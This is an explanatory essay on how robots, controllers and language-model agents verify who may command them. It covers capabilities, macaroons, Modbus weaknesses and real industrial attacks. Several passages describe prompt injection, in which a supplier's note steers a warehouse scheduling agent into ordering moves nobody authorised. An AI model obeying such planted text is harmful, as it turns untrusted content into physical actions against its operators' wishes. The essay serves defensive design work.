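# Command authority and peer authentication in fleets of robots and software agents

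## What a machine must check before it obeys a command

Command authority is the right to have a machine carry out a given action. Peer authentication is how one robot or software agent checks that a message really comes from the robot or agent it appears to come from. Both became practical problems once machines began to take orders from other machines as well as from people. A pump may take orders from a control room, a warehouse robot from the software that directs its fleet, and one program from another. Some fleets are too large for anyone to read every order. Amazon, which had 1.56 million employees at the end of 2024, deployed its one-millionth robot in mid-2025 (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Machines in such fleets therefore need a rule for which orders to obey.

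*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes a general form for such a rule, in which a guard, called a reference monitor, protects each object. The guard checks the source of a request and the operation it asks for against a rule stating who may perform that operation on that object. On a single computer, identifying the source is easy because the operating system carries every request and tracks which user each program is acting for. Across a network it is harder because a request may pass through several machines, some more trustworthy than others, before it reaches the guard. A robot fleet is such a network, and the objects it must protect are heavy and mobile.

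### One command in a warehouse

An example warehouse has a human supervisor, two robots that carry shelves, and two programs, a fleet manager and a scheduling agent. The fleet manager assigns jobs to the robots and plans their routes. The scheduling agent reads the day's deliveries and asks the fleet manager for the moves they require. Under the warehouse's rules, only the supervisor and the fleet manager may send a robot to a bay. The robots are peers, meaning machines in the same system as opposed to human operators. Each may ask the other to give way in an aisle but may not order it to do anything else. The scheduling agent may request moves only for deliveries that the supervisor has released. No robot may enter a bay while a person is working in it.

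Robot 2 now receives the command "robot 2, move to bay 4". Five questions bear on whether it should go.

| Question about the command | Name of the check |
|---|---|
| Who sent it? | Authentication |
| Did anything alter it on the way? | Integrity |
| Is it new, or a recorded copy sent again? | Freshness |
| May this sender have this done to this robot now? | Authorization |
| On whose behalf did the sender give it? | Delegation |

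Delegation means passing some of one's authority to another party, who then acts with it. The person, organisation or machine on whose behalf a command is given is the principal. (Lampson and colleagues use that word more widely, for any source of a request.)

A command can pass one of these checks and fail the next. Suppose the fleet manager opens a connection to robot 2 and proves its identity, but a faulty or hostile device on the route then changes "bay 4" to "bay 1". Robot 2 has correctly identified the fleet manager but received the wrong order. For this reason, *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) distinguishes two kinds of authentication. One verifies the party at the far end of a connection, and the other verifies the origin of a particular piece of data. The second kind requires integrity, because nobody can verify the source of a message that has changed since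 it was sent. An integrity check can detect the change but cannot restore the original, so robot 2 has to refuse the command and wait for another copy.

An unaltered message may also be old. Suppose the fleet manager sends robot 2 to bay 4 on Monday, and a recorded copy of that message arrives on Tuesday. The text is intact and originally came from the fleet manager, but as Shirey notes, data can pass a check of its origin and still date from any time in the past. The usual remedy is to put a running number or a time inside the protected part of the message and have the robot refuse any number it has already seen. Robots need this more than most computers do, because a move that was safe on Monday may be unsafe on Tuesday if someone is standing in the bay.

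If robot 1 sends the command, robot 2 should still refuse, even though robot 1 is a genuine member of the fleet and its message is intact and two seconds old. Under the house rules, robot 1 has no authority to send robot 2 anywhere. If robot 2 checked only that the message came from another member of the fleet, it would obey. Authorization also depends on the time of the command. The fleet manager may send robot 2 to bay 4 at nine o'clock, but not at noon, when a worker is restocking the bay.

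Even an order from the fleet manager can lack valid delegation. Suppose the scheduling agent requests the move and the fleet manager passes it on. Robot 2 receives a new, intact order from a sender authorized to give it. But the supervisor never released a delivery that called for the move. The agent requested it because of a note that a supplier had attached to a shipment. The supplier, who had no authority over the robots, has in effect used the fleet manager's. A program that is led to use its own authority for a requester who lacks it is called a confused deputy.

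The request came without proof that the supervisor had authorized it. Lampson and colleagues write "B for A" for a party B that acts on behalf of A. A must state that B may act for it, and B must accept. B can't simply quote A, since B may be mistaken or lying. The grant lapses after a short time, 30 minutes in their example, unless A renews it. In the warehouse, the supervisor would issue a statement that the scheduling agent may request moves for one named delivery until noon, and the fleet manager would ask to see it.

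### Where the checks can sit

Commands travel through a fleet in three usual ways, and each offers different places for a guard.

With a central controller, every order comes from one program. VDA 5050, an interface that the German automotive and machinery industry associations developed jointly, uses this design. In the current version, VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), the controller stores the site's route network as a graph, with places as nodes and the stretches between them as edges. The graph can include restrictions on which robots may use which edges. The controller does not send these restrictions to the robots; it leaves forbidden edges out of their orders. Keeping the rules in one place lets an operator change them once for the whole fleet. However, a robot ordered across a forbidden edge has no copy of the restriction to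 check the order against, so anyone who can impersonate the controller can bypass these rules.

Authority is also hard to revoke when a robot is offline. A VDA 5050 robot that loses its connection keeps its order and continues to the last point the controller has released. If the supervisor cancels the move while the robot is disconnected, the robot does not receive the cancellation.

A message broker is a program that sits between sender and receiver. It accepts messages on named channels, called topics, and passes copies to every machine subscribed to that topic. VDA 5050 combines a broker with a central controller. The controller gives the orders, and the broker carries them using MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol. In the warehouse, robot 2 would subscribe to its own order topic and the fleet manager would publish there. A broker can restrict who publishes on each topic, so it is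 a natural place for a check. For example, a VDA 5050 guide from the software vendor Cybus has customers create separate roles for the vehicles and the controller, each with only the permissions it needs. With such roles, the broker can refuse an order that robot 1 tries to publish to robot 2.

The interface does not require anyone to set this up. VDA lists cybersecurity among the subjects that the specification does not cover, and leaves message protection to the broker's configuration. Two warehouses could both fully comply with VDA 5050, yet the broker in one would block robot 1's order and the broker in the other would deliver it. Robot 2 could not tell the difference, because it sees only a message on its order topic.

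A designer can also put the check before the broker. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes a system in which the MQTT broker only carries messages, and a separate step must approve each command before publication. If communication fails, the system rejects the command. The approval step verifies physical safety, but a check on the sender's authority could run at the same point.

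In a direct peer-to-peer fleet, robots exchange messages with no program between them, so each robot must check commands itself. To do this, it needs its own copy of the rules and a way to recognise every peer. Robots commonly get their identities from a central service, which *RoboComm* (2025) treats as a possible single point of failure. In *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026), each robot uses its own sensors to estimate whether an incoming link is compromised. Measurements of the radio signal, for example, can help expose one attacker posing as many robots. But this estimate covers only the link, so it would not stop a robot from obeying a genuine peer's command when it should refuse. *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (2026) compared peer-to-peer, mixed and planner-led teams of robots controlled by language models. It found that in the peer-to-peer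 teams, messages carried authority without any further check of the evidence behind them.

### Signatures, shared keys and certificates

Robot 2 can check for itself who sent a message, whatever route the message took, only if the message includes proof of its sender. Cryptography offers two main kinds of proof.

A public-key signature uses a private key, which the fleet manager keeps secret, and a public key, which it can give to anyone. To sign a command, the fleet manager runs the text through a hash function, which reduces a message of any length to a short fixed-length value that changes if the message changes. It then uses the private key to transform that value into the signature. Robot 2 computes the hash of the text it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches. A match establishes that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text, which provides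 both authentication and integrity. Robot 2 can verify the fleet manager's signature but cannot produce one, and it can show the signed command to anyone else as evidence. The signature can show that the command is fresh only if the signed text includes a number or a time. A valid signature also doesn't prove authority, because robot 1 can correctly sign an order it isn't permitted to give.

A message authentication code does a similar job with a single secret key that sender and receiver share. The fleet manager computes a short code from the command and the key, and robot 2 repeats the computation and checks that the codes match. This takes much less computing than a signature, which matters on small controllers. But anyone who can check a code can also make one. If the fleet manager shares a key with robot 2 alone, robot 2 knows that a valid code it did not make itself came from the fleet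 manager, but it cannot prove this to anyone else. Lampson and colleagues therefore used shared keys for most traffic between two machines and public-key signatures for statements that a third machine had to verify. If the whole fleet shares one key, robot 1 can make codes that robot 2 cannot distinguish from the fleet manager's, so robot 2 can tell only that some member of the fleet sent the message.

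Certificates let robot 2 know whose public key it holds, which signatures alone do not establish. A certificate is a statement that ties a name to a public key, signed by a certification authority that the robots already trust. In the procedure Lampson and colleagues describe, a new machine generates its own key pair on installation and gives out the public half, and an administrator certifies that this key belongs to this machine. Robot 2 then needs to store only the authority's public key to recognise any machine in the warehouse, including ones that arrive later. The certificate establishes only a machine's name, so the house rules must still determine what that machine may do.

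Keys leak and machines go out of service, so certificates need an expiry date or a way to be revoked. Lampson and colleagues favoured short lifetimes with regular renewal, but admitted that renewal requires a source that is both highly secure and always reachable, which is very hard to build. They also left availability out of their model. That omission is tolerable for a file server, but a robot is a hazard if it rejects a genuine order to stop because a certificate expired overnight.

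### When the command is a sentence

The scheduling agent could be an ordinary program with fixed rules, but increasingly it would be a language-model agent. In such a program, a large language model reads text, chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a function that requests a move from the fleet manager. This is a working definition. Anthropic (2026), which develops such models, wrote to the US government that the term "AI agent" has no settled meaning yet. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, gives a similar description in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It describes an agent as at least one generative model plus software that gives it tools, possibly with several sub-agents.

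People and other agents can command such a system in ordinary sentences. In June 2026 Amazon presented a new version of its Proteus warehouse robot that takes instructions in plain language and has no programming interface, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s new Proteus robot takes plain-language orders, headed to Europe in 2027* (2026).

Checks for authentication, integrity and freshness work on a natural-language command as they do on any other text. Authorization is harder because a rule about who may send which robot to which bay requires a specific robot and bay, and a command like "make some room by the door before the truck comes" doesn't identify either. In these systems, the model translates the command into those specifics. *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues, 2026) presents such a translation for twenty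 simulated robots. A command like "Move cargo from Security to Admin" becomes a plan in a fixed format, with named robots and destinations. Ordinary software then checks the plan and may correct it before the robots move.

The fixed format gives a guard something definite to check, but a plan can fit the format and still not be what the person asked for. In three of 13 simulation runs under language-model control, Tuzov and colleagues found saved plans that sent an extra robot to a pickup already assigned to another, which the format allowed. In another session, the operator asked for a column and got a valid plan for robots side by side. A signature on the supervisor's sentence would not have helped in either case, because it covers the sentence and not the plan the model made from it.

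The model also reads text that nobody meant as a command, such as delivery notes, web pages and messages from other agents. Prompt injection occurs when a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of attacks on robots that run on such models, that what used to be only content can "acquire physical authority". They counted 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences up to August 2026, and found that trust between agents was among the less studied areas.

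Standards for the fifth question, on whose behalf an agent acts, are at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft for NIST, asked the public how an agent should prove its authority for a specific action and how to handle delegation when it acts for someone else. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

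## Capabilities and the confused deputy, 1966 to 2014

In the warehouse, the fleet manager moved a robot in response to a supplier's note, using its own authority for a request that had none. Operating system designers met the same problem decades earlier, when many users began to share one computer. Their main solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that names an object and grants the right to use it in specified ways. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the term in 1966, according to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter in a history of such systems.

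Dennis and Van Horn designed a supervisor, the core program that controls a shared computer. It keeps a list of capabilities for each running computation. Each entry points to one object, such as a segment of stored data, and specifies what the computation may do with it, such as run it, read it, or read and change it. A program uses a segment by giving the position of its entry in the list. If there is no entry at that position, the supervisor suspends the computation and alerts the one that started it.

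One computation could also start another and give it a shorter list of capabilities. The designers intended this for debugging. A programmer could run a faulty program with access to only a few segments, so that its errors could not destroy anything else. The parent could pass on the right to run a segment without the right to read it, but it could not pass on a right it lacked. Narrowing a capability before passing it on is now called attenuation.

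### Two ways to record a permission

The other common method keeps the permissions with the object. Both methods can start from the same table, with a row for each party and a column for each object. For part of the warehouse, it might look like this:

| | Gate of bay 4 | Route map |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | open, lock | read, change |
| Fleet manager | open | read, change |
| Robot 1 | none | read |

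An access list is one column of the table, stored with the object. The list for the bay 4 gate would show that the supervisor and the fleet manager may open it, and a guard would check each requester against the list. A capability list is one row, stored with the party that holds the permissions. The fleet manager would hold a capability for the gate and use it to open the gate.

With an access list, a requester names the object and the guard decides separately whether to allow the request, whereas a capability combines the name and the permission. This difference decided the outcome of an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

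### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier, with some inessential details changed. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics for Tymshare on which language features its customers used, and recorded them in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To let the compiler write to STAT, staff gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in its own directory. That directory also held BILL, the file of billing information.

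A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for its debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a call to open the file for writing. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write to files in SYSX and opened the file. Tymshare lost its billing information when the debugging output overwrote it.

The access checks worked correctly. The operating system identified the compiler as the program making the request, and the rules allowed the compiler to write there. But nothing checked on whose behalf it was writing. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the license from Tymshare. It was supposed to use the license for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which one a given write should use. *Capability Myths Demolished*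 (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Such permissions apply to everything the program does, whoever asked for it.

Hardy considered several repairs to the compiler and rejected them all. It could refuse output files in other directories, but users had good reasons to name such files. It could refuse files in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to files there. It could refuse BILL alone, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until staff granted the license, and to notice the problem they would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

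Tymshare fixed the immediate flaw by adding a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. The compiler could then open the output file on the user's authority alone, and a request for BILL would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the new call did not cover permissions for things other than files. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and when Hardy last wrote them down, they took fourteen "ands" and "ors".

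With capabilities, Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for STAT, and the user would hand over a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. The compiler would write its statistics using the first capability and its debugging output using the second. A user who may not write to BILL would have no capability for it to hand over, and typing its name would do nothing because the compiler would no longer look up names. Each write would use the authority of one specific capability, so the compiler would need no extra rule about whose permission applies. Hardy's company later built an operating system, KeyKOS, entirely on capabilities. He had feared that capabilities would fill the computer's storage, but found that his capability-based systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms.

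The same change would have prevented the supplier's note from triggering the move in the warehouse. The fleet manager would require a capability for the move, and the supervisor would create that capability when releasing a delivery. The supplier never had the capability, so it couldn't have included it in the note, even if the note contained the words "bay 4".

### Objections to capabilities

Few mainstream systems followed KeyKOS. Miller and colleagues blamed this partly on what they considered false beliefs about capabilities, including the belief that it makes no difference whether a system uses access lists or capabilities. The two seem to hold the same information if access lists are the columns of a table and capability lists are its rows.

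They replied that the table shows permissions at one moment and leaves out how programs use and change them. An access list always needs a separate set of names for objects, so a program can name BILL without having any right to it. An access list also has to name the parties that hold permissions, which is practical for a few hundred user accounts but not for programs that start and stop constantly. Systems with access lists therefore tend to give every program all the permissions of the user running it. A capability system can give each running program its own short list of permissions.

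*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) later formalized this reply. It defines a small programming language and two sets of rules for running programs in it. The access-control rules check permission when a program writes to an object. The capability rules stop a program from obtaining a reference it may not use. The access-control rules allow every step that the capability rules allow, but they also let a program copy a reference to a forbidden object, which the capability rules do not. The two are therefore not equivalent, at least for capabilities in which holding a reference always gives the right to use it.

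A more serious objection concerned confinement, which means keeping authority or information from spreading beyond a chosen group. In 1984 Boebert argued that a pure capability system could not stop secrets from leaking. Suppose a low-clearance program may write to a public file, and a high-clearance program may read both that file and secret ones. The low-clearance program can store its write capability for the public file in the file itself. The high-clearance program can then read the capability and use it to copy secrets into the file.

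Miller and colleagues accepted the argument for systems in which a program can send a capability wherever it can send data, but pointed out that most capability systems control the two separately. In KeyKOS, for example, the right to read data from a file does not include the right to take capabilities out of it. These systems also let a program pass a capability only to programs it already holds a capability to contact. An operator can therefore confine a group of programs by giving them no connection to the outside. Miller and colleagues cited a formal proof, published in 2000, that a system with separate controls on data and capabilities can enforce confinement.

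The third objection was that nobody can take a capability back. Miller and colleagues agreed that this is literally true in the systems they defended, but showed how to cancel the access a capability gives. In the warehouse, the supervisor would give the scheduling agent a capability for a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the gate of bay 4, instead of a direct capability for the gate. The supervisor would keep a switch that turns the forwarder off. Once it is off, the agent's capability is useless, and so is any copy the agent has passed on. Redell had described this method in 1974. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro explain why earlier analyses had "proven" it impossible. Those analyses considered only who held which permission, but a forwarder controls access through its behavior.

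These replies work best inside one computer, where an operating system can see every capability and control how it moves. Between robots, a capability has to travel as bits in a message. Anyone who can read it can copy it and send it on, so Boebert's objection still applies unless the designer adds other protection. A forwarder can block a request that passes through it, but it can't recall an offline robot that has already entered the bay. A fleet operator can look up who may enter bay 4 in an access list, whereas capabilities for the bay may be scattered across the fleet.

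### Macaroons

By 2014 most web services relied on bearer tokens, strings that give their holder access with no further proof of identity, such as the browser cookie that keeps a user logged in. These tokens are simple and efficient, but a holder who wants to share part of the access usually has to hand over all of it or ask the service for a new token. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a bearer token that any holder can narrow without contacting the service. It consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions (called "caveats" in the paper) and a single message authentication code (called a "signature").

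The service computes the code with HMAC, a standard way to make one from a key and a text. It starts with a secret root key K and the token's identifier:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

Whoever adds a restriction then uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

sₙ = HMAC(sₙ₋₁, restriction n)

The token includes only the latest signature. Each new signature replaces the one before it.

Suppose the fleet manager controls the bay gates and at 09:00 gives robot 1 a token to enter bay 4 for ten minutes. Robot 1 finds a second shelf there and needs robot 2 to fetch it, but only in the next five minutes. It adds two restrictions and sends the narrower token to robot 2.

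| Added by | Text in the token | Signature after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet manager | identifier 7301 | s₀ = HMAC(K, "7301") |
| Fleet manager | bay = 4 | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "bay = 4") |
| Fleet manager | time before 09:10 | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "time before 09:10") |
| Robot 1 | time before 09:05 | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "time before 09:05") |
| Robot 1 | robot = 2 | s₄ = HMAC(s₃, "robot = 2") |

Robot 1 received the first three lines and s₂. Robot 2 receives all five lines and s₄. At the gate, robot 2 presents the token, and the fleet manager uses the identifier to find K, recomputes the chain and compares the result with s₄. The fleet manager then checks every restriction against the request. If robot 2 arrives at 09:07, the signature is correct, but the gate stays shut because the request fails the time restriction.

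Robot 2 can't get the lost five minutes back. To remove robot 1's restrictions, it would have to present the first three lines with s₂, but it has only s₄. HMAC can't be inverted, so robot 2 can't compute s₃ or s₂ from s₄. If it deletes or edits a line and keeps s₄, the fleet manager's recomputed value will not match. Any holder can add a restriction, because the only key required is the current signature. But adding "time before 10:00" would not help robot 2, because the fleet manager requires all the restrictions to hold, and the 09:05 limit still applies.

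*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally defines security for macaroons and analyses several ways to build them. Birgisson and colleagues report that López-Alt completed security proofs for three constructions.

The mathematics protects a token's restrictions but doesn't prevent the token from being copied. Robot 1 still holds s₂ and can use the wider token until 09:10. If robot 2 overhears robot 1 presenting that token over an unencrypted link, it can copy s₂ and escape the narrower limits. A restriction such as "robot = 2" makes a stolen token less useful, but only if the fleet manager can authenticate the robot at the gate. This partly answers Boebert's objection for tokens made of bits, because robot 1 can limit who can use a copy even though it can't control who receives one.

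Macaroons can also require proof from a third party. In the warehouse, a safety scanner in the bay may be a better source than the fleet manager on whether a person is working there. Robot 1 can add a restriction requiring a fresh statement from the scanner that the bay is empty. To add it, the robot chooses a new secret key and puts two encrypted copies of the key in the token. The scanner can decrypt one copy, which comes with the condition to check. The fleet manager can decrypt the other, using a signature it recomputes anyway when checking the chain. If the bay is empty, the scanner issues a second macaroon that starts from the new key and expires within seconds. Robot 2 presents both tokens together, and the fleet manager can verify the scanner's statement without any prior arrangement with the scanner.

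Short lifetimes are also one way to handle revocation, and they are practical because the computation is so fast. On a 2.33 GHz server, Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds to compute one HMAC, compared with 458 to create an RSA public-key signature and 27 to verify one. The service can also keep its root keys in a database and cancel a token by deleting the token's root key.

The design that makes macaroons fast also means that only the service that issued one can check it. As with any shared key, a gate that held K to check tokens could also create unrestricted ones. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version that avoids this but requires much more computation. Macaroons also have no formal standard, which Madden (2024) lists among the reasons not to use them. They remain a candidate format for giving AI agents limited permissions, for instance in Semgrep's *Security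 Like It's 1977* (2026).

### Valid permissions, bad decisions

Capabilities make confused deputies easier to avoid, but a programmer can still build one. In the mailing-list thread *Confused deputy*, Karp (2026) asked whether anyone had proved them impossible in a capability system. The first person to reply said that a program can keep its own capabilities in a table and let a client choose one by name, which recreates the conditions of Hardy's compiler. Mark Miller, who co-wrote *Capability Myths Demolished*, answered that a deputy is safe if requesters can designate objects only by handing over capabilities. He added that this restriction is severe and that many normal programs don't satisfy it, although most of those programs are not vulnerable in practice.

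Rajani and colleagues found a further gap. In Hardy's case the user chose which file the compiler would overwrite, but a requester may also influence what a trusted program writes to a file that the program itself chose. Their example is a web server that copies text from a visitor into a protected database. A capability system allows this because the server is authorized to write to the database and the visitor never names it. Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities prevent all such attacks if neither the trusted program nor the memory it starts with contains a capability for anything the attacker wants to change and could not change directly. A program that breaks this condition may still be safe, for example if it always writes the same value to the same place, but the proof does not cover it. Hardy's repaired compiler would break the condition if an attacker's target were the statistics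 file, because the compiler must hold a capability for that file.

Whether this gap counts as a confused deputy depends on the definition. In the mailing-list thread, Karp reserved the term for a program that uses its permissions on an object someone else designated, which would exclude the database example. Rajani and colleagues include it because the visitor still causes a change they had no authority to make. Their broader definition fits the warehouse better, since an order's contents can cause harm even when it names the right robot and the right bay.

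One proposed defense tracks where data comes from. The system labels each value with the least trusted source that influenced it, and blocks writes of that value to any object the source could not have changed directly. In the small programming language used in the proposal, this stops every attack that meets the proposal's definition, provided that the labels also record when untrusted data determined which instruction ran next. The defense also blocks some harmless programs, and programmers must explicitly exempt cases where outside influence is intended, such as a bill that depends on the size of the customer's program.

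No form of capability ensures that its holder uses a legitimate permission wisely. Suppose the supervisor gives the scheduling agent a token for moves into bay 4 until noon, and three released deliveries are waiting. A supplier's note describes one of them as urgent, so the agent sends it first and leaves a shipment of medicine at the door. The token is genuine, and the agent has obeyed all its restrictions. To prevent this mistake with a capability, the supervisor would have had to foresee it and specify the delivery order in the token.

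## Industrial protocols that obey any sender, 1979 to 2024

Capabilities and access lists both rely on a guard that checks each request. Many of the controllers that run pumps, boilers and power grids had no such guard. They belong to operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that run physical processes. Many receive commands through Modbus, a protocol from 1979 first used by Modicon's programmable logic controllers, which are small, rugged computers that read sensors and switch equipment on and off. In *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems*, Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara (2024) say the protocol is popular because it is open and not tied to any one maker's hardware.

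### One master on one cable

Early Modbus systems ran over serial cables inside a plant. The serial specification, Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS over Serial Line* (2006), allows one master at a time, usually a control computer, and up to 247 other devices. Only the master may start an exchange, and the other devices respond to its requests but never address each other. A pump controller can therefore treat any request it receives as coming from the master, because nothing else on the cable is supposed to send requests. These systems relied on restricted physical access to the plant instead of authenticating senders.

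A request has four parts:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Address | The number of the device that should act |
| Function code | The kind of action, such as reading or writing a stored value |
| Data | Which value, and what to write there |
| Error check | A number computed from the rest of the message |

None of these fields identifies the sender. The address in a request is the receiving device's, and the master has no address. The error check detects noise on the line, but it uses no secret key, so anyone who changes a message can compute a correct new value. The message contains no timestamp or sequence number, so a device can't tell a new command from a recorded copy. Before acting, the device checks that the request is well formed and within its capabilities, but not whether the sender is allowed to make it. Of the five checks in the warehouse example, Modbus performs only the integrity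 check, and it protects only against accidental changes.

Richard Robinson, chief executive of the industrial security firm Cynalytica, told Industrial Cyber that designers built most of these systems well before the internet, for isolated sites where nobody required authentication (*OT:ICEFALL vulnerabilities raise few eyebrows, though OT cybersecurity defenses must be bolstered*). In his view, adding authentication would usually have made the processes less efficient.

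Controllers had little memory or computing power, and the cables were slow. At 9,600 bits per second, a common speed, a request to read one value takes eight bytes and about nine milliseconds. Adding a 64-byte signature, a common size today, would make the request nine times as long. Because the master deals with one device at a time, signing its requests to 100 devices would add about seven seconds to each round, not counting the time devices would need to check the signatures. A short message authentication code would have added far less time, but someone would have had to install a secret key in every device and replace it whenever it leaked.

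### The same messages on a network

Manufacturers later carried Modbus over Ethernet and TCP/IP, the protocols of office networks and the internet. They kept the function code and the data and put a new header in front. oneM2M's *Introduction to Modbus* notes that only the master may send a command on a serial cable, but any device can on Ethernet. A device on Ethernet therefore could not tell from the wiring who had sent a command.

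The new header did not make up for this. It contains a transaction number, a code for the protocol, the length of the message and an identifier for the device that should act. The device copies the transaction number into its reply so that the sender can match replies to requests, but does not use it to check that a message is fresh.

Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Messaging on TCP/IP Implementation Guide* (2006) describes an optional list of network addresses from which a device will accept connections. This is a partial defense at best, because an address shows where a connection appears to come from but does not identify who is using the computer there, and a computer on the list may send any command. The guide lets the programmer decide whether a site is critical enough to need the list.

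Gateways extended the problem to old equipment. A gateway accepts requests from the network and repeats them on a serial cable, where it acts as the master. A pump controller from the 1980s that had only ever received commands from one control computer would now obey anyone who could reach the gateway. The gateway is a confused deputy, as described in the previous section, because it uses its position on the cable to act for requesters who have no such position. The Modbus Organization's *Specifications and Implementation Guides* now include a secure version of the protocol that uses certificates, but few operators use it.

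### Orders from strangers

The earliest widely known attack on such a system used radio. Vitek Boden had been site supervisor for Hunter Watertech, a contractor that installed radio-controlled sewage equipment for the Maroochy Shire Council in Queensland, Australia. He resigned in December 1999, and the council then declined to hire him. From February to April 2000 he sent commands to the pumping stations from his car, using a laptop, a two-way radio and one of the contractor's control computers. Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, count at least 46 such occasions. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel.

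The network had 142 pumping stations. Each message included the number of the station it supposedly came from, but nothing verified that number. When an investigator traced the false messages to station 14, he found the station working normally. He renumbered it as station 3, so that any further message from "14" had to be false. The intruder then used number 1, and on the last night, when he disabled alarms at four stations, he used number 4. Police stopped Boden's car that evening, and the faults ended with his arrest. A court sentenced him to two years in prison.

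Abrams and Weiss list device authentication among the controls that could have prevented or limited the attack. Authentication might not have been enough, because Boden had a genuine control computer, and any key stored in it would have kept working until the council revoked it.

The plainest case of an unprotected protocol came much later, in the Ukrainian city of Lviv, where attackers sent Modbus commands to the controllers of a district heating company on the night of 22 January 2024. The controllers began to report false measurements, the system responded to them, and customers lost heating in sub-zero temperatures. Graham and colleagues, who work for the industrial security firm Dragos, report that the company supplied over 600 apartment buildings and needed almost two days to recover. In The Record's *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter*, Ukraine's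 security service gave a much smaller figure, more than 600 households, and said that the company restored service quickly. The two accounts agree on the method, but the scale remains uncertain.

The commands in Lviv came directly from the attackers' machines. The intruders may have entered nine months earlier through a flaw in a router, and the company had not adequately separated that router and its servers from the heating controllers. Once the intruders could reach the controllers, they did not have to authenticate. Graham and colleagues judge that they used FrostyGoop, the first known malware to cause physical effects through Modbus. The malware is simple and exploits no flaw in the protocol, since Modbus is designed for reading and writing values. Signed commands would have hindered the intruders but might not have stopped them, because they had also stolen user credentials from the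 company's systems and might have found signing keys stored in the same place.

### Orders from a trusted computer

In other attacks, the intruders first took over a computer that was authorized to command the controllers. TRITON, malware discovered in 2017, targeted safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers shut a process down when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. The security firm FireEye, which responded to the incident, reported that the attackers had gained remote access to the engineering workstation, the computer that staff used to program the controllers. The attackers tried to load new code from it. Some controllers detected a fault and went into their safe state, which shut the plant down.

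Forescout, another industrial security firm, lists TRITON among the attacks that abused functions lacking basic protection. The safety controllers did accept programs without proof of who had sent them, but the attackers' programs came from the workstation that was supposed to send them. If the controllers had required a signature and the workstation had held the key, the attackers could have had their code signed too. A signature would have stopped them only if the key had been stored off the workstation, for instance on a card that an engineer had to insert.

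On 17 December 2016 part of Kyiv lost power for an hour. The loss was about 200 megawatts, roughly a fifth of the city's consumption, according to lecture notes from LMU (2026). The security company ESET later analysed Industroyer, also called CrashOverride, which was malware capable of such an attack. ESET at first left open whether it had caused the blackout (*Industroyer*, 2017). *Industroyer*, by Cherepanov and Lipovsky, describes how the malware could operate switches and circuit breakers directly through four industrial protocols. As in Lviv, it used the protocols exactly as their designers had intended, according to ESET's account in Information Security Buzz.

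Again, nothing authenticated the sender. However, *Anatomy of an attack* (Slowik, 2018) shows that the attackers broke into the utility's control network before they ran the components that communicated with the breakers. Signed commands might have stopped Industroyer, which formed its own messages. They would have been less useful against intruders who controlled the computers operators normally use to open breakers, since those computers must be able to sign commands.

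The blackout could have been worse, because the attackers also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it. Dragos found that this attempt failed. The underlying weakness remained after the incident, and Forescout names a successor, Industroyer2, among later malware that relied on similar functions.

### Two surveys of controllers

After the discovery in 2010 of Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges through Siemens controllers, some specialists complained that critics were singling out Siemens when all controllers had the same weaknesses. Dale Peterson, founder of the consulting firm Digital Bond, decided to test this claim. He announced in *PLC Security* a study called Project Basecamp, which would cover at least six widely deployed devices with Ethernet connections. Researchers would spend at least 40 hours on each device, looking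 for eight categories of weakness.

The team presented its results on 19 January 2012. A second post, *PLC Security*, lists seven devices from six manufacturers, one of which stopped working early in the tests. The researchers found backdoors, poorly protected passwords, and devices on which an outsider could replace the control program or the firmware, the built-in software. They had not told the manufacturers beforehand, according to *S4 Disclosure of PLC Vulnerabilities in Major ICS Vendors*, an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and they released working attack code for one General Electric product. The results showed that Siemens was not a special case, though seven hand-picked devices can't establish how common such weaknesses were.

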